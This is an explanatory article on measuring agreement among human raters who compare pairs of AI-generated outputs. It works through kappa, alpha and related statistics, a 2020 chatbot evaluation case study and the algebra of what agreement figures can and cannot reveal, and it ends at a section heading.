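# Why human raters disagree when comparing two generated outputs, and how to test whether the systems differ

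## Pairwise comparison and the measurement of agreement

Pairwise human evaluation compares generative AI systems, which are programs that write text or make images on request. A person reads a prompt, looks at one output from each of two systems, and says which is better. Researchers can rank the systems once they have enough verdicts over enough prompts. They also use the verdicts to check automatic judges, which are language models that compare outputs in place of people, and developers train models on them.

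Human raters often disagree about which of two outputs is better. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of short stories by language models, two readers of the same pair of stories preferred the same one 51.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement this low could mean that the systems are equally good, in which case a ranking of them is worth little. It could also mean that readers want different things, and then a ranking may still describe the average reader quite well. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the agreement figure measures, which depends heavily on how the study counts agreement.

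### From prompt to win rate

An item is one prompt and the two outputs being compared. A rater is a person who judges items (much of the literature says "annotator"). Researchers like pairwise comparison because comparing two outputs is easier for a rater than scoring one, especially when no single answer is correct. There is some evidence that raters also agree more when they compare outputs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, the correlation between one rater's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 when raters compared pairs, and from 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored one output at a time.

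*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually full protocol for collecting verdicts on more than 5,000 research questions, each with two long reports. The 16 raters all held at least a master's degree, and before starting, each had to match the researchers' own verdicts on 80% of 20 practice pairs. Raters saw the question with the two reports side by side, labeled "Report 1" and "Report 2", and read both in full before comparing them. Software shuffled the order for every item, so that a habit of favoring the left-hand report could not help one system, and removed anything that would identify the source. The researchers asked raters to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and collected a new verdict when someone took less than three. At least three raters judged each item, and the majority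 verdict became its label.

Lv and colleagues do not let raters call a tie, meaning that neither output is better. When ties were allowed in their pilot studies, borderline pairs were the noisiest part of the data, so they force a choice and rely on the majority vote to handle raters' uncertainty. Forced choices may record indifference as preference, a drawback the short-story study acknowledges in its own method.

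Other studies let raters choose a tie. Three raters can then each choose a different option, which leaves no majority. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated dementia care, records such a split as a tie. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) drops the item when computing which system won.

The final result is a win rate. An item's preference share, *p*, is the fraction of all possible raters who would choose system A's output on that item, and A's win rate, *W*, is the average of *p* over items. Some studies estimate the win rate by counting votes. In one setting of the short-story study, for example, GPT-5 got 60.0% of the votes against GPT-4o. Other studies count majority labels, which can exaggerate a lead. If 60% of raters would prefer A's output on each item, counting votes gives A a win rate of about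 60%, counting three-rater majorities gives about 65%, and counting the majorities of very large panels gives nearly 100%.

### Four measures on one small table

Raw agreement is the chance that two raters of the same item give the same verdict. In the invented example below, three raters judge six items and may call a tie.

| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Pairs of raters who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
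| 1 | A | A | A | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | A | A | B | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | A | tie | A | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | B | B | tie | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | B | B | B | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | A | B | tie | 0 of 3 |

Nine of the 18 pairs agree, so raw agreement is 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead uses "raw agreement" for the share of items on which all raters agree, which here is two of six, or 33%.

Some agreement would occur even if raters ignored the outputs. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement $P_o$, subtracts the agreement $P_e$ that chance would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

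$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the chance level. The versions differ in how they work out $P_e$.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, applies to two particular raters and calculates chance agreement from how often each rater gave each verdict. Raters 1 and 2 agree on four items of six, or 0.667. Rater 1 said A four times and B twice, while rater 2 said A twice, B three times and tie once. Two people drawing verdicts at random in those proportions would agree with probability (4/6)(2/6) + (2/6)(3/6) + (0/6)(1/6) = 0.389. Kappa is therefore (0.667 − 0.389)/(1 − 0.389) = 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.25 for raters 1 and 3. It gives exactly 0 for raters 2 and 3, because they agree on two items of six, which is the agreement expected by chance.

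Fleiss' kappa (1971) works for any number of raters by pooling their verdicts. The table has eight As, seven Bs and three ties, so $P_e$ = (8/18)² + (7/18)² + (3/18)² = 0.377, and kappa is (0.500 − 0.377)/(1 − 0.377) = 0.20.

Krippendorff's alpha is computed from disagreement and equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between raters of the same item and $D_e$ is the disagreement between two verdicts picked at random from the whole table. Here $D_o$ is 0.5. Two verdicts drawn without replacement from the 18 differ with probability 0.660, so alpha is 1 − 0.5/0.660 = 0.24. Alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only because $D_e$ excludes pairs of a verdict with itself, and the difference shrinks as the number of verdicts grows. In the short-story study, with 420 overall verdicts, alpha is 0.038 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.035.

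Alpha can also be calculated when verdicts are missing, and it can give some disagreements more weight than others. If a tie is placed halfway between A and B and the distances are squared, a disagreement between A and B counts four times as much as one between A and a tie. Alpha for the same 18 verdicts then rises from 0.24 to 0.43. For one set of 1,200 votes, Song and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, which treats all disagreements alike, and an alpha of 0.59, which places ties in the middle.

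Weighted versions of Cohen's kappa serve the same purpose for graded verdicts such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, two large public collections of human preferences.

### What counting rules do to the figure

How ties are counted makes the largest difference. Of the nine disagreeing pairs in the small table, six have one rater calling a tie and the other choosing an output, and three have one rater choosing A and the other B. Raw agreement is 50% if those six pairs count as disagreements, 67% if each counts as half an agreement, 83% if they count as full agreements, and 75% if they are left out.

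Real data show much the same pattern. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts compare machine-written research reports. Agreement was 55.0% when a tie against a choice counted as disagreement, and 82.9% under a looser rule that a footnote describes as half credit. But half credit could raise agreement to at most 77.5%, because it can recover at most half of the missing 45 points. The 82.9% figure is consistent with full credit. If full credit was used, about 28 of the 45 points come from one expert seeing a tie where the other saw a winner, and the other 17 come from experts picking opposite winners.

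That 62% is close to the figure in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), where 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a choice of one output. Some apparent disagreement about preference is therefore a difference in how readily raters call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of pairs that a rater called ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Raters who called more ties also agreed less with the consensus.

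Lopsided verdicts cause a different problem, because kappa can be zero even when raters almost always agree. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) asked two raters whether 200 test items for AI assistants were properly constructed. (This was a quality check on a benchmark, not a comparison of outputs, but the same arithmetic applies.) One rater accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. Chance agreement is 1 × 0.995 + 0 × 0.005, which is also 99.5%, so kappa is 0. On another question, one rater rejected three of 400 situations and the other rejected six different ones, so they agreed on 97.75%, but kappa was −0.010. On a third, both raters accepted everything, so kappa was undefined because its formula became zero divided by zero.

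Kilem Gwet's coefficient AC1 is a common remedy. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), raters answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases, and on those answers kappa was 0.411 while AC1 was 0.846. Both values correspond to raw agreement of about 88%, but they are calculated with different levels of chance agreement. The level is 79% for kappa, because two people who nearly always say no will nearly always match, and 21% for AC1. Both calculations are valid, but a reader who sees only one result can easily draw the wrong conclusion, because kappa mainly reflects agreement on the rare answer and AC1 gives much more weight to agreement on the common one.

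In pairwise comparison, the skew can also come from how researchers label verdicts, so the same verdicts can give different values of kappa. Suppose that on every item, nine raters in ten would prefer system A. Two raters then agree 82% of the time. If researchers record each verdict as "A" or "B", chance agreement is also 82% and kappa is 0. If they record it as "left" or "right", and each item's order is random but the same for all its raters, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64.

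The way verdicts are labelled can also inflate alpha. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* reports an alpha of 0.47 for pairs of answers from six models, with each verdict coded as the name of the preferred model or as a tie. Each item compares only two models, so raters who chose between them at random would agree half the time. But if the six names are used equally often, alpha's formula puts chance agreement at one in six, and pure guessing would score 0.40. If guessers called a tie on a quarter of the items, the score would drop to about 0.22, still well above zero. The published 0.47 therefore shows less agreement than the same value would in a two-system comparison.

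### The share that matches the majority

Malaviya and colleagues, who tested whether added context helps raters agree, used another measure. For each item, they calculated the share of raters who gave the most common verdict, then averaged these shares over items. A unanimous item scores 100%, a two-to-one split 67%, and a three-way split 33%. The small table scores 72% on this measure, compared with a raw agreement of 50%.

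The measure gives high values even by chance because each rater's own verdict counts toward the majority it is compared with. If three raters choose between two options by flipping coins, they are unanimous with probability 1/4 and split two to one with probability 3/4, so the expected share is (1/4)(1) + (3/4)(2/3) = 75%. With a tie as a third, equally likely option, they are unanimous with probability 1/9, split two to one with probability 2/3, and split three ways with probability 2/9. The expected share is then 1/9 + (2/3)(2/3) + (2/9)(1/3) = 17/27, or about 63%. When ties are rarer than wins, the chance level falls between these two figures. It is about 69% if one verdict in ten is a tie.

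With three raters and two options, raw agreement is twice the majority share minus one, so a majority share of 80% corresponds to raw agreement of 60%.

In the 2024 results, agreement among the human raters without added context ranged from 66.0% to 71.3% across three pairs of systems, with ties nominally excluded. The lowest value is below two-thirds, which is impossible when three raters each choose between two options, so the count must include three-way splits. The chance level is therefore between 63% and the high sixties, and agreement was at most about eight points above it.

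### Published figures

Studies from 2025 and 2026 span nearly the whole range from chance to strong agreement. Four belong beside those already described:

- *Whose Gold?* (2026) returned to MultiPref and found that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time.
- *ReFigBench* (2026) tested systems that rebuild scientific figures as editable slides.
- *SocialArena* (2026) tested the social intelligence of language models.
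- *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) had three people apply a fixed comparison protocol to 100 items.

| Study | Raters and options | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | seven raters, forced choice | raw agreement; Fleiss' kappa | 51.9%; 0.035 |
| *Whose Gold?* | two experts, five-point scale | raw agreement | 49.9% |
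| Hwang and colleagues | two experts, ties allowed | raw agreement, strict on ties | 55.0% |
| *ReFigBench* | two or more raters on 154 pairs | raw agreement | 59.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | three to five raters, graded verdicts | weighted Cohen's kappa | 0.268; 0.389 |
| *SocialArena* | three raters, four labels | all three agree | 39.2% |
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | two options | raw agreement; Fleiss' kappa | 72.1%; 0.421 |
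| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | five raters, ties allowed | Krippendorff's alpha, coded by model | 0.47 |
| Song and colleagues | three raters, ties allowed | Fleiss' kappa; ordinal alpha | 0.52; 0.59 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | three raters, four labels | Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 |

The percentages in the last column cannot be used to rank the studies, because the level of agreement expected by chance differs between them. The 39.2% in *SocialArena* is the lowest figure but not the worst result, since it counts only items on which all three raters agreed, and three people choosing at random among four labels would all agree on 6.25% of items. Two of the three agreed on a further 52.5%, so raw agreement between two raters is about 57%, against a chance level of 25%. The 49.9% in *Whose Gold?* also comes from a scale with more than two answers,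 so it is a better result than the 51.9% for short stories.

The Fleiss' kappas range from 0.035 to 0.71, and the difference is hard to interpret even though they are the same statistic. In the study with the lowest kappa, seven students said which of two stories they preferred overall. In the study with the highest, three people followed set criteria, and the paper concludes that its labels are "objectively decidable". The two studies used different prompts, systems, instructions and raters, so comparing them cannot show which of these affected agreement.

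Rules of thumb do not settle how much agreement is enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls a kappa above 0.6 acceptable and above 0.8 strong, while Lv and colleagues review any batch below 0.4. These cutoffs suit tasks where each item has a correct label and disagreement means someone made a mistake, but a preference may have no correct label.

### Four explanations

Raters may disagree because the prompt is underspecified, meaning that it omits the purpose, reader or criteria needed to judge which answer is better. Malaviya and colleagues give the example "Is coffee good for you?", where the better answer depends on whether the person asking has high blood pressure. Raters who don't know this must guess, and their guesses differ. If this is the main cause of disagreement, supplying the missing facts should raise agreement.

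Another explanation for disagreement is that the systems are nearly equivalent, with a win rate against each other close to one half. When two outputs are equally good, raters have no shared reason to prefer one, so agreement should recover when a strong system is compared with a weak one. This explanation requires the outputs to be close in quality on each item, because two systems could each win half the items by a wide margin, and raters would then agree on every one.

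Raters differ in taste when they consistently value different things, as when one prefers short answers and another thorough ones. If a disagreement comes from taste rather than error, each rater should give the same verdict on seeing an item again (self-agreement), and the disagreement should persist with better instructions and more careful raters.

The remaining explanation is poor rating. A careless rater gives verdicts that do not depend on the outputs, and an unqualified one may try hard and still miss what matters. Better screening or a different pool of raters should help. Researchers sometimes exclude a rater they suspect of poor rating before they publish an agreement figure. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* reports an alpha of 0.47 that excludes a sixth rater, who agreed with the other five less than they agreed with one another.

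More than one of these causes can affect the same item. For example, the short-story study argues that the stories were so close in quality that each reader's own priorities decided the choice.

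## A chatbot study with low agreement and significant rankings

*An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (Lee, Lim and Sedoc, 2020) compared ten chatbots and several sets of human replies. Fleiss' kappas were between 0.1 and 0.5, yet many of the differences between systems were statistically significant. The paper attributes the disagreement to the instructions, the prompts and some of the raters. The chatbots date from 2020 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so the ranking is out of date. But the appendix gives the votes for every pair of systems, which readers can use to check these explanations.

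### Collecting the votes

The procedure comes from ChatEval, a public platform for testing chatbots (Sedoc, Ippolito and colleagues, 2019). A crowd worker read one or more turns of a conversation and two possible replies, then picked the one that "sounds better given the previous things said" or called a tie. Usually three workers judged each item, and the platform shuffled the order of the replies. Workers earned one cent per verdict and spent about six seconds on each.

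The strongest systems were Facebook's Blender and Microsoft's DialoGPT. ConvAI2 was a basic model built for a 2018 chatbot competition. The prompts came from five sources, and Lee and colleagues tested each pair of systems separately on the prompts from each source. A p-value below 0.05 means that equally good systems would produce a lead that large less than 5% of the time.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Pairs compared | Pairs with p below 0.05 |
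|---|---|---|---|
| Three-turn conversations for learners of English | 200 | 22 | 21 |
| Hand-written prompts, many of them questions | 200 | 46 | 28 |
| Film dialogue | 1,000 | 10 | 4 |
| Remarks that people made to chatbots | 200 | 15 | 4 |
| Twitter threads | 200 | 15 | 4 |

The significant results come mostly from the first two sets. On the other three, most pairs showed no significant difference, even with 3,000 votes per pair on the film dialogue.

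In the hand-written set, Blender beat a set of human replies by 40% of votes to 30%, with 30% ties, and the p-value rounds to zero. Raters may simply have liked longer answers, since Blender's replies averaged 16.3 words and the human replies 2.9. The published counts imply a kappa of only 0.03, meaning that raters of the same prompt agreed barely more than chance. The result is still significant because the test depends only on the overall split of the 600 votes, which clearly favoured Blender.

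### Correlation as a second measure

To explain how they could rank systems despite low agreement, Lee and colleagues say that significance testing does not require agreement, and they cite two papers for this claim. The claim is true, but Amidei, Piwek and Willis do not argue it in either paper. In *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018), they argue that some disagreement is inherent in judging language. In *Agreement is overrated* (2019), they propose that researchers report correlation alongside agreement.

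The 2019 paper starts from a survey of 135 studies of text-generating systems. Only 24 reported any agreement figure, and most of those figures were below 0.67, the level below which data should be discarded under a common rule. Amidei and colleagues think the rule is too strict for judgments of qualities such as fluency, where two people can validly disagree. They suggest checking whether one rater's scores predict another's. A strict rater and a lenient one may rarely give the same score but still rank the texts in the same order.

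Their clearest example is a set of 5,822 image captions that three experts scored from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, but the correlation was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second tended to score higher than the first, and the third higher than the second.

A correlation that high is less impressive than it looks because the coefficient was Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. Gamma counts only pairs of texts that neither rater tied. It is the share of these pairs that the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Leaving out ties tends to raise the value, as Amidei (2021) acknowledges in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a doctoral thesis that extends the argument.

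On short yes-or-no tests, gamma can be almost meaningless. In a pilot with ten questions, three native English speakers had a perfect gamma on fluency but a kappa below 0.4. If one rater says no to one of ten questions and another says no to five, gamma is 1 when the first rater's no is among the second's five and −1 when it isn't. Two raters whose answers were unrelated would therefore have an even chance of a perfect score.

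Two raters' scores can correlate perfectly even when one rater always scores higher, as James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a recent guide to agreement measures. For example, if one rater gives three texts 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is perfect, but the raters never give a text the same score.

Pairwise comparison removes most of this problem, because a strict rater is strict about both outputs. The rest is mainly a difference in how readily raters call a tie. Suppose one rater chooses A on 50 items and B on another 50. A second rater makes the same choice on 20 items from each group and calls the other 60 ties. They agree on 40% of items and kappa is 0.25, but they never pick opposite winners, and gamma is 1.

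In the chatbot study's conversations for English learners, Blender beat ConvAI2 by 60% to 5%, with 35% ties. All three raters agreed on 74 of the 200 prompts. On another 110, some raters chose a tie and the rest chose the same system. Raters picked opposite winners on only 16. Kappa is 0.17 with verdicts coded by system.

Even here, the correlation between two raters of the same prompt is only about 0.2, counting a vote for Blender as 1, a tie as 0 and a vote for ConvAI2 as −1, so correlation does not explain the significant result. The raters agreed on which system was better overall, but one rater's vote on a given prompt did little to predict another's. Correlation and kappa both measure how well raters match on individual prompts, so both can be low even when the overall winner is obvious.

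### Unspecific instructions and weak prompts

Lee and colleagues' first explanation for the disagreement is that the instructions were not specific, and they cite the ChatEval paper as support. But in that paper, Sedoc and colleagues name two other causes, the vagueness of the prompt and the similarity of the systems. They found weighted kappas from 0.2 to 0.54 in 18 earlier experiments on the ChatEval platform. All the raters in the 2020 study worked from the same general instructions, so its data cannot show whether more specific ones would have helped.

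The second explanation is that some prompts were poor tests. To find them, Lee and colleagues used item-total correlation, a method from educational testing. Students with high total scores do well on a good exam question and students with low totals do badly, so scores on the question correlate with the totals. If the correlation is near zero, the question does not measure what the rest of the exam measures, and examiners may drop it. The chatbot study applied this method with prompts as the questions and chatbots as the students.

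Many of the Twitter and film prompts had low correlations. The remarks made to chatbots were better but still included more weak prompts than the hand-written set or the learners' conversations, so Lee and colleagues focused on those last two sets.

A clear prompt can still have a low correlation, because a question doesn't separate chatbots if they all get it right or all get it wrong. Sedoc and colleagues, using a related method called item response theory, give "my name is david . what is my name ?" as a clear prompt that barely separates chatbots, and "tell me something about your parents ?" as one that separates them well, even though it is far more open-ended.

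Cause and effect are also hard to separate. If the systems are nearly equal on a whole set of prompts, their totals differ mostly by chance, and no prompt can correlate strongly with those totals. Only four of the 15 pairs of systems differed significantly on the Twitter prompts. Those prompts may have made the systems hard to tell apart, or the systems may have been about equally good at answering tweets, which would make the prompts look weak.

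### Agreement and the margin of victory

Lee and colleagues also found that raters agreed more when one system won by a wider margin. The winner's share of non-tie votes correlated positively with the number of unanimous prompts. Blender and DialoGPT were compared on all five sets, and their results show how large the effect can be. The last column gives the share of unanimous prompts expected if each rater had voted at random in the proportions of the overall vote.

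| Prompt set | Blender / DialoGPT / tie | All three raters agree | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' conversations | 79% / 10% / 11% | 60.0% | 49.5% |
| Hand-written | 40% / 36% / 24% | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| Film dialogue | 36% / 38% / 26% | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| Remarks to chatbots | 29% / 30% / 41% | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| Twitter | 32% / 32% / 36% | 12.0% | 11.2% |

Most of the jump from 12% to 60% occurs because chance agreement is higher when 79% of all votes go to one system. Agreement exceeds chance by about ten percentage points on the learners' conversations and by almost nothing elsewhere.

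Kappa for the learners' conversations again depends on how the verdicts are labeled. It is 0.20 when they are coded by system and about 0.52 when they are coded as left or right, if all raters of an item saw the same order. The top of the reported range, 0.5, looks more like the left-right value.

Either the extra context or a wider gap in quality between the replies could have raised agreement on the learners' set. The two systems and the instructions were the same on every set, but only the learners' set gave raters three turns of conversation to read. The longer prompts also changed the replies. Lee and colleagues note that DialoGPT did worse in longer conversations and that Blender made better use of what came before, so the gap in quality was wider too.

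Some of the published counts are probably wrong. For three pairs on the hand-written set, the appendix lists only two, three and five unanimous prompts out of 200, when random voting would produce between 20 and 35.

### Seven raters and 54 wrong choices

The third explanation, bad raters, came from a result that looked wrong. ConvAI2 beat Blender on the hand-written prompts by 37% of votes to 35%, even though its replies were often irrelevant. When someone asked for help with morality, ConvAI2 answered "I hard work in a factory every day", while Blender asked what kind of help the person needed. Lee and colleagues checked the votes by hand and found 54 cases in which a rater had chosen the clearly worse reply. Seven raters cast all 54 votes, and their kappas with other raters were negative on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that these raters guessed at random, but concede that a few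 of the roughly one thousand raters could look this bad by chance.

The surprising win was a lead of only about 12 votes in 600 (p = 0.35), so it needed no special explanation. Blender had won easily on the learners' conversations, and the puzzle is why it did not do so here.

Seven people guessing probably can't explain agreement this low. Someone choosing at random among two replies and a tie picks the worse reply about a third of the time, so 54 wrong choices suggest around 160 guessed votes. If careful raters had cast the other 440 or so, agreement should have been well above chance. But the three raters were unanimous on only 23 prompts, about as many as random voting would produce. Across all seven of Blender's pairings with other chatbots on this set, raters were unanimous on 165 of 1,400 prompts, against 166 expected by chance. Either many more than seven people rated carelessly,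 or something went wrong in recording the votes, such as losing track of which reply appeared first. Lee and colleagues looked closely only at the pairing with the odd result.

The usual remedy is to remove raters who disagree with the rest, which ChatEval does automatically. Sedoc and Ungar (2020), in *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, ran similar comparisons and dropped anyone whose correlation with other raters was below 0.05. According to the paper's appendix, keeping those raters would have increased the standard error by only 10%.

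This kind of screening also removes some careful raters. The 2020 study collected about 89,000 votes, or roughly 90 per rater. With that many votes each, a careful rater whose true correlation with the others is 0.1 will have a negative measured correlation about one time in six by chance. Removing raters with negative correlations also raises the agreement figure, whether or not they were careless.

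Lee and colleagues arrived at all three explanations after collecting the votes. They did not deliberately vary any of the suspected causes, so their data cannot show how much each one lowered agreement.

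## What an agreement figure implies: the algebra

Quite different causes of disagreement can produce exactly the same value of an agreement statistic, so Lee and colleagues could not have worked out how much each suspected cause contributed by choosing a different statistic. Some algebra shows why, and what else a study would have to record.

We assume for now that raters must choose A or B, are drawn at random from a large pool, and judge each item independently of one another.

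### Raw agreement

On an item with preference share $p$, two raters both choose A with probability $p^2$ and both choose B with probability $(1-p)^2$. Expected raw agreement is the average over items, which a bar denotes here:

$$P_o = \overline{p^2 + (1-p)^2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\overline{(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2}$$

The second form holds because $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p)$ and $p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} - (p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2$. Raw agreement therefore depends on how far each item's split is from even, not on which system it favors. Expected agreement is always at least 50%, although observed agreement in a small panel can fall below that by chance.

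Because of the squaring, the agreement rate is lower than the majority's share. Raters who divide 60 to 40 on every item agree only 52% of the time. A 70 to 30 division gives 58%, and a 90 to 10 division gives 82%. The 51.9% in the short-story study is close to chance, but it is also about what would occur if 60% of readers preferred the same story in every pair.

### Kappa and the choice of labels

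If researchers record each verdict as "A" or "B", chance agreement is $P_e = W^2 + (1-W)^2$, where $W$ is A's win rate. Subtracting it from $P_o$ leaves twice the variance of $p$ across items, and $1 - P_e$ equals $2W(1-W)$, so Fleiss' kappa estimates

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{W(1-W)}$$

Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, defined kappa this way for medical diagnosis, where $p$ is the chance that a given patient receives a positive diagnosis. The denominator is the largest variance possible at that win rate, which occurs when raters are unanimous on every item. Kraemer also interprets kappa as the chance that a second rater chooses A when the first chose A, minus the chance that the second chooses A when the first chose B. With a win rate of 50% and a kappa of 0.24, those two chances are 62% and 38%. *Estimating rater agreement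 in 2x2 tables* shows that Cohen's kappa and three similar coefficients are equivalent in large samples under Kraemer's model, so the choice among them matters little here.

Raw agreement has an extra component that kappa lacks:

$$P_o = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2(W - \tfrac{1}{2})^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The middle term comes from one system's overall lead, and the last from differences between items. Kappa coded by system uses only the last.

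Coding votes by screen position makes kappa include one system's lead over the other. If all raters of an item see the same random order, the share choosing the left-hand output is $p$ on about half the items and $1-p$ on the others, which averages to one half whatever the win rate. Its variance is $\overline{(p-\frac{1}{2})^2}$, and dividing by ¼ gives a kappa of $2P_o - 1$, which is raw agreement rescaled so that 50% becomes zero. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed the same rescaling for paired comparisons in 1940 and called it *u*. The R documentation for *kendall.u* gives its minimum as −1/3 for three raters, since two of any three people must agree when there are only two options.

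If each rater sees a separately shuffled order, "left" means different outputs to different people, and position-coded kappa is zero however well they agree. But separate shuffling also removes the false agreement that position bias creates. If raters see no difference between the outputs but choose the left-hand one 60% of the time, those shown the same order will agree on a system 52% of the time. Kappa coded by system is then 0.04, slightly more than the short-story study's 0.035. Shuffling separately for each rater reduces it to zero. For automatic judges, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, instead show each pair in both orders. They average the log-odds of choosing A across the two orders, which cancels the position bias and leaves the preference.

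### Three ways to reach 62%

Three invented studies each have raw agreement of 62%. In all three, A is the favorite on half the items, so the win rate is 50% and kappa is 0.24 under either coding.

In one study, 51% of the raters guess, and the rest are careful and always pick the better output. Two randomly chosen raters are both careful with probability 0.49², or 24%, and such pairs always agree. In every other pair at least one rater is guessing, so the two agree half the time. The expected agreement rate is 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 62%.

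In another, all the raters are careful, but only 24% of the items have a clear winner. The outputs on the other 76% are so close that each rater chooses at random. The sum is the same, 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.62.

In the last case, nobody guesses and no item is a close call. Raters fall into two groups, 74.5% and 25.5% of the total, that prefer opposite outputs on every item. Two raters agree when they come from the same group, which has probability 0.745² + 0.255², again 62%.

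Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, pointed out that in psychiatric diagnosis many different judging processes lead to the same kappa, so nobody can infer the process from kappa. An equally serious problem is that a reader could easily describe two groups of doctors as "80% reliable" even though their kappas differ widely. If 80% of cases are clear, half of them positive, and doctors guess on the rest, kappa is 0.80. If doctors instead have an 80% chance of being right on every case, kappa is 0.36.

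### What separates the cases

The easiest additional evidence to collect is self-agreement, which is how often a rater gives the same verdict when judging an item twice. A rater who chooses A on an item with probability $q$ will give different verdicts with probability $2q(1-q)$. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) derives this expression for survey answers. Guessers repeat themselves half the time and careful raters always do, so self-agreement in the study with guessers is 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 74.5%. It is 62% with coin-flip items, the same as agreement between raters, and 100% with opposed tastes.

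Self-agreement exceeds raw agreement by twice the variance of $q$ among raters of the same item, averaged over items. The gap therefore measures lasting differences between raters. It is zero for the coin-flip items, 12.5 points for the guessers and 38 points for the taste groups. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) propose a similar reading for text labeling in *Consistency is Key*. They attribute low agreement between raters to differing perspectives if self-agreement is high, and to ambiguity, difficulty or poor work if self-agreement is low too.

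Their own small test did not support this. Two researchers labeled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and the labels did not predict either kind of agreement. But the researchers agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, so the test was unlikely to find a relationship even if one existed.

A more basic difficulty is that several explanations can produce the same raw agreement and self-agreement. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that everyone has a fixed preference and reports the wrong choice with probability $t$, which makes self-agreement $1 - 2t(1-t)$. An error rate of 15% gives 74.5%, close to the 75–77% measured in the paper. Now suppose that all raters report the wrong choice 15% of the time and that 15% of them have the opposite preference. Raw agreement is then 62%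 and self-agreement is 74.5%, the same as in the study where half the raters guess.

What does differ is the agreement between particular pairs of raters over many items.

| Study | Self-agreement | Pairs of raters | Split on each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of raters guess | 74.5% | 24% of pairs always agree; the rest agree half the time | 74.5 to 25.5 |
| 76% of items are coin flips | 62% | every pair agrees 62% of the time | unanimous on 24%; even on the rest |
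| Taste groups of 74.5% and 25.5% | 100% | 62% of pairs always agree; the rest never do | 74.5 to 25.5 |
| Taste groups of 85% and 15%, all slipping 15% of the time | 74.5% | 74.5% agreement within a group, 25.5% across groups | 74.5 to 25.5 |

None of the differences in the third column affect Fleiss' kappa. *Rating experiments in forestry*, a study of how foresters mark trees, points out that kappa depends only on how many votes each tree received, regardless of who cast them. Three of the four studies in the table would have the same distribution of vote counts even with a thousand raters per item.

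The coin-flip study would have a different share of unanimous items from the others, but only with large panels. Three raters making forced choices are unanimous on 43% of items in all four studies, because the unanimous share with three raters is always $(3P_o - 1)/2$. Ten raters per item would be unanimous on 24% of items in the coin-flip study and on 5% in the others. Kraemer proposed plotting these shares to see what kind of population a study has, but warned that enough verdicts per item may be hard to obtain.

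The model in *The Meaning of Kappa* (Guggenmoos-Holzmann, 1996) can be fitted with as few as three verdicts per item because it assumes that every item is either clear or a guess, with the same odds for all guesses. In one example, a pathologist examined 70 prostate biopsies three times each. Kappa was 0.79, but the estimated share of clear biopsies was only 65%, with a wide margin of error. Three verdicts per item are enough to fit the model but not to test its assumption.

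Detecting raters who guess requires pairs of raters who have judged many of the same items. If either rater in a pair is guessing, the two will agree on ten items in a row only about once in a thousand tries. In crowd work, two raters often have too few items in common for this check.

A rater who guesses at random has, on average, a kappa of zero with every other rater. The seven suspected guessers in the chatbot study scored below zero, but Lee and colleagues had selected them for choosing bad replies, and that selection alone would lower their kappas.

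Unqualified raters are harder to detect. A rater who cannot check the facts in two answers may reliably prefer the longer one. Such raters repeat their verdicts and agree with one another, so in the data they look like a group with a shared taste. Showing that they are wrong requires an outside standard, such as a known factual error in the output they chose.

### Where vague prompts fit

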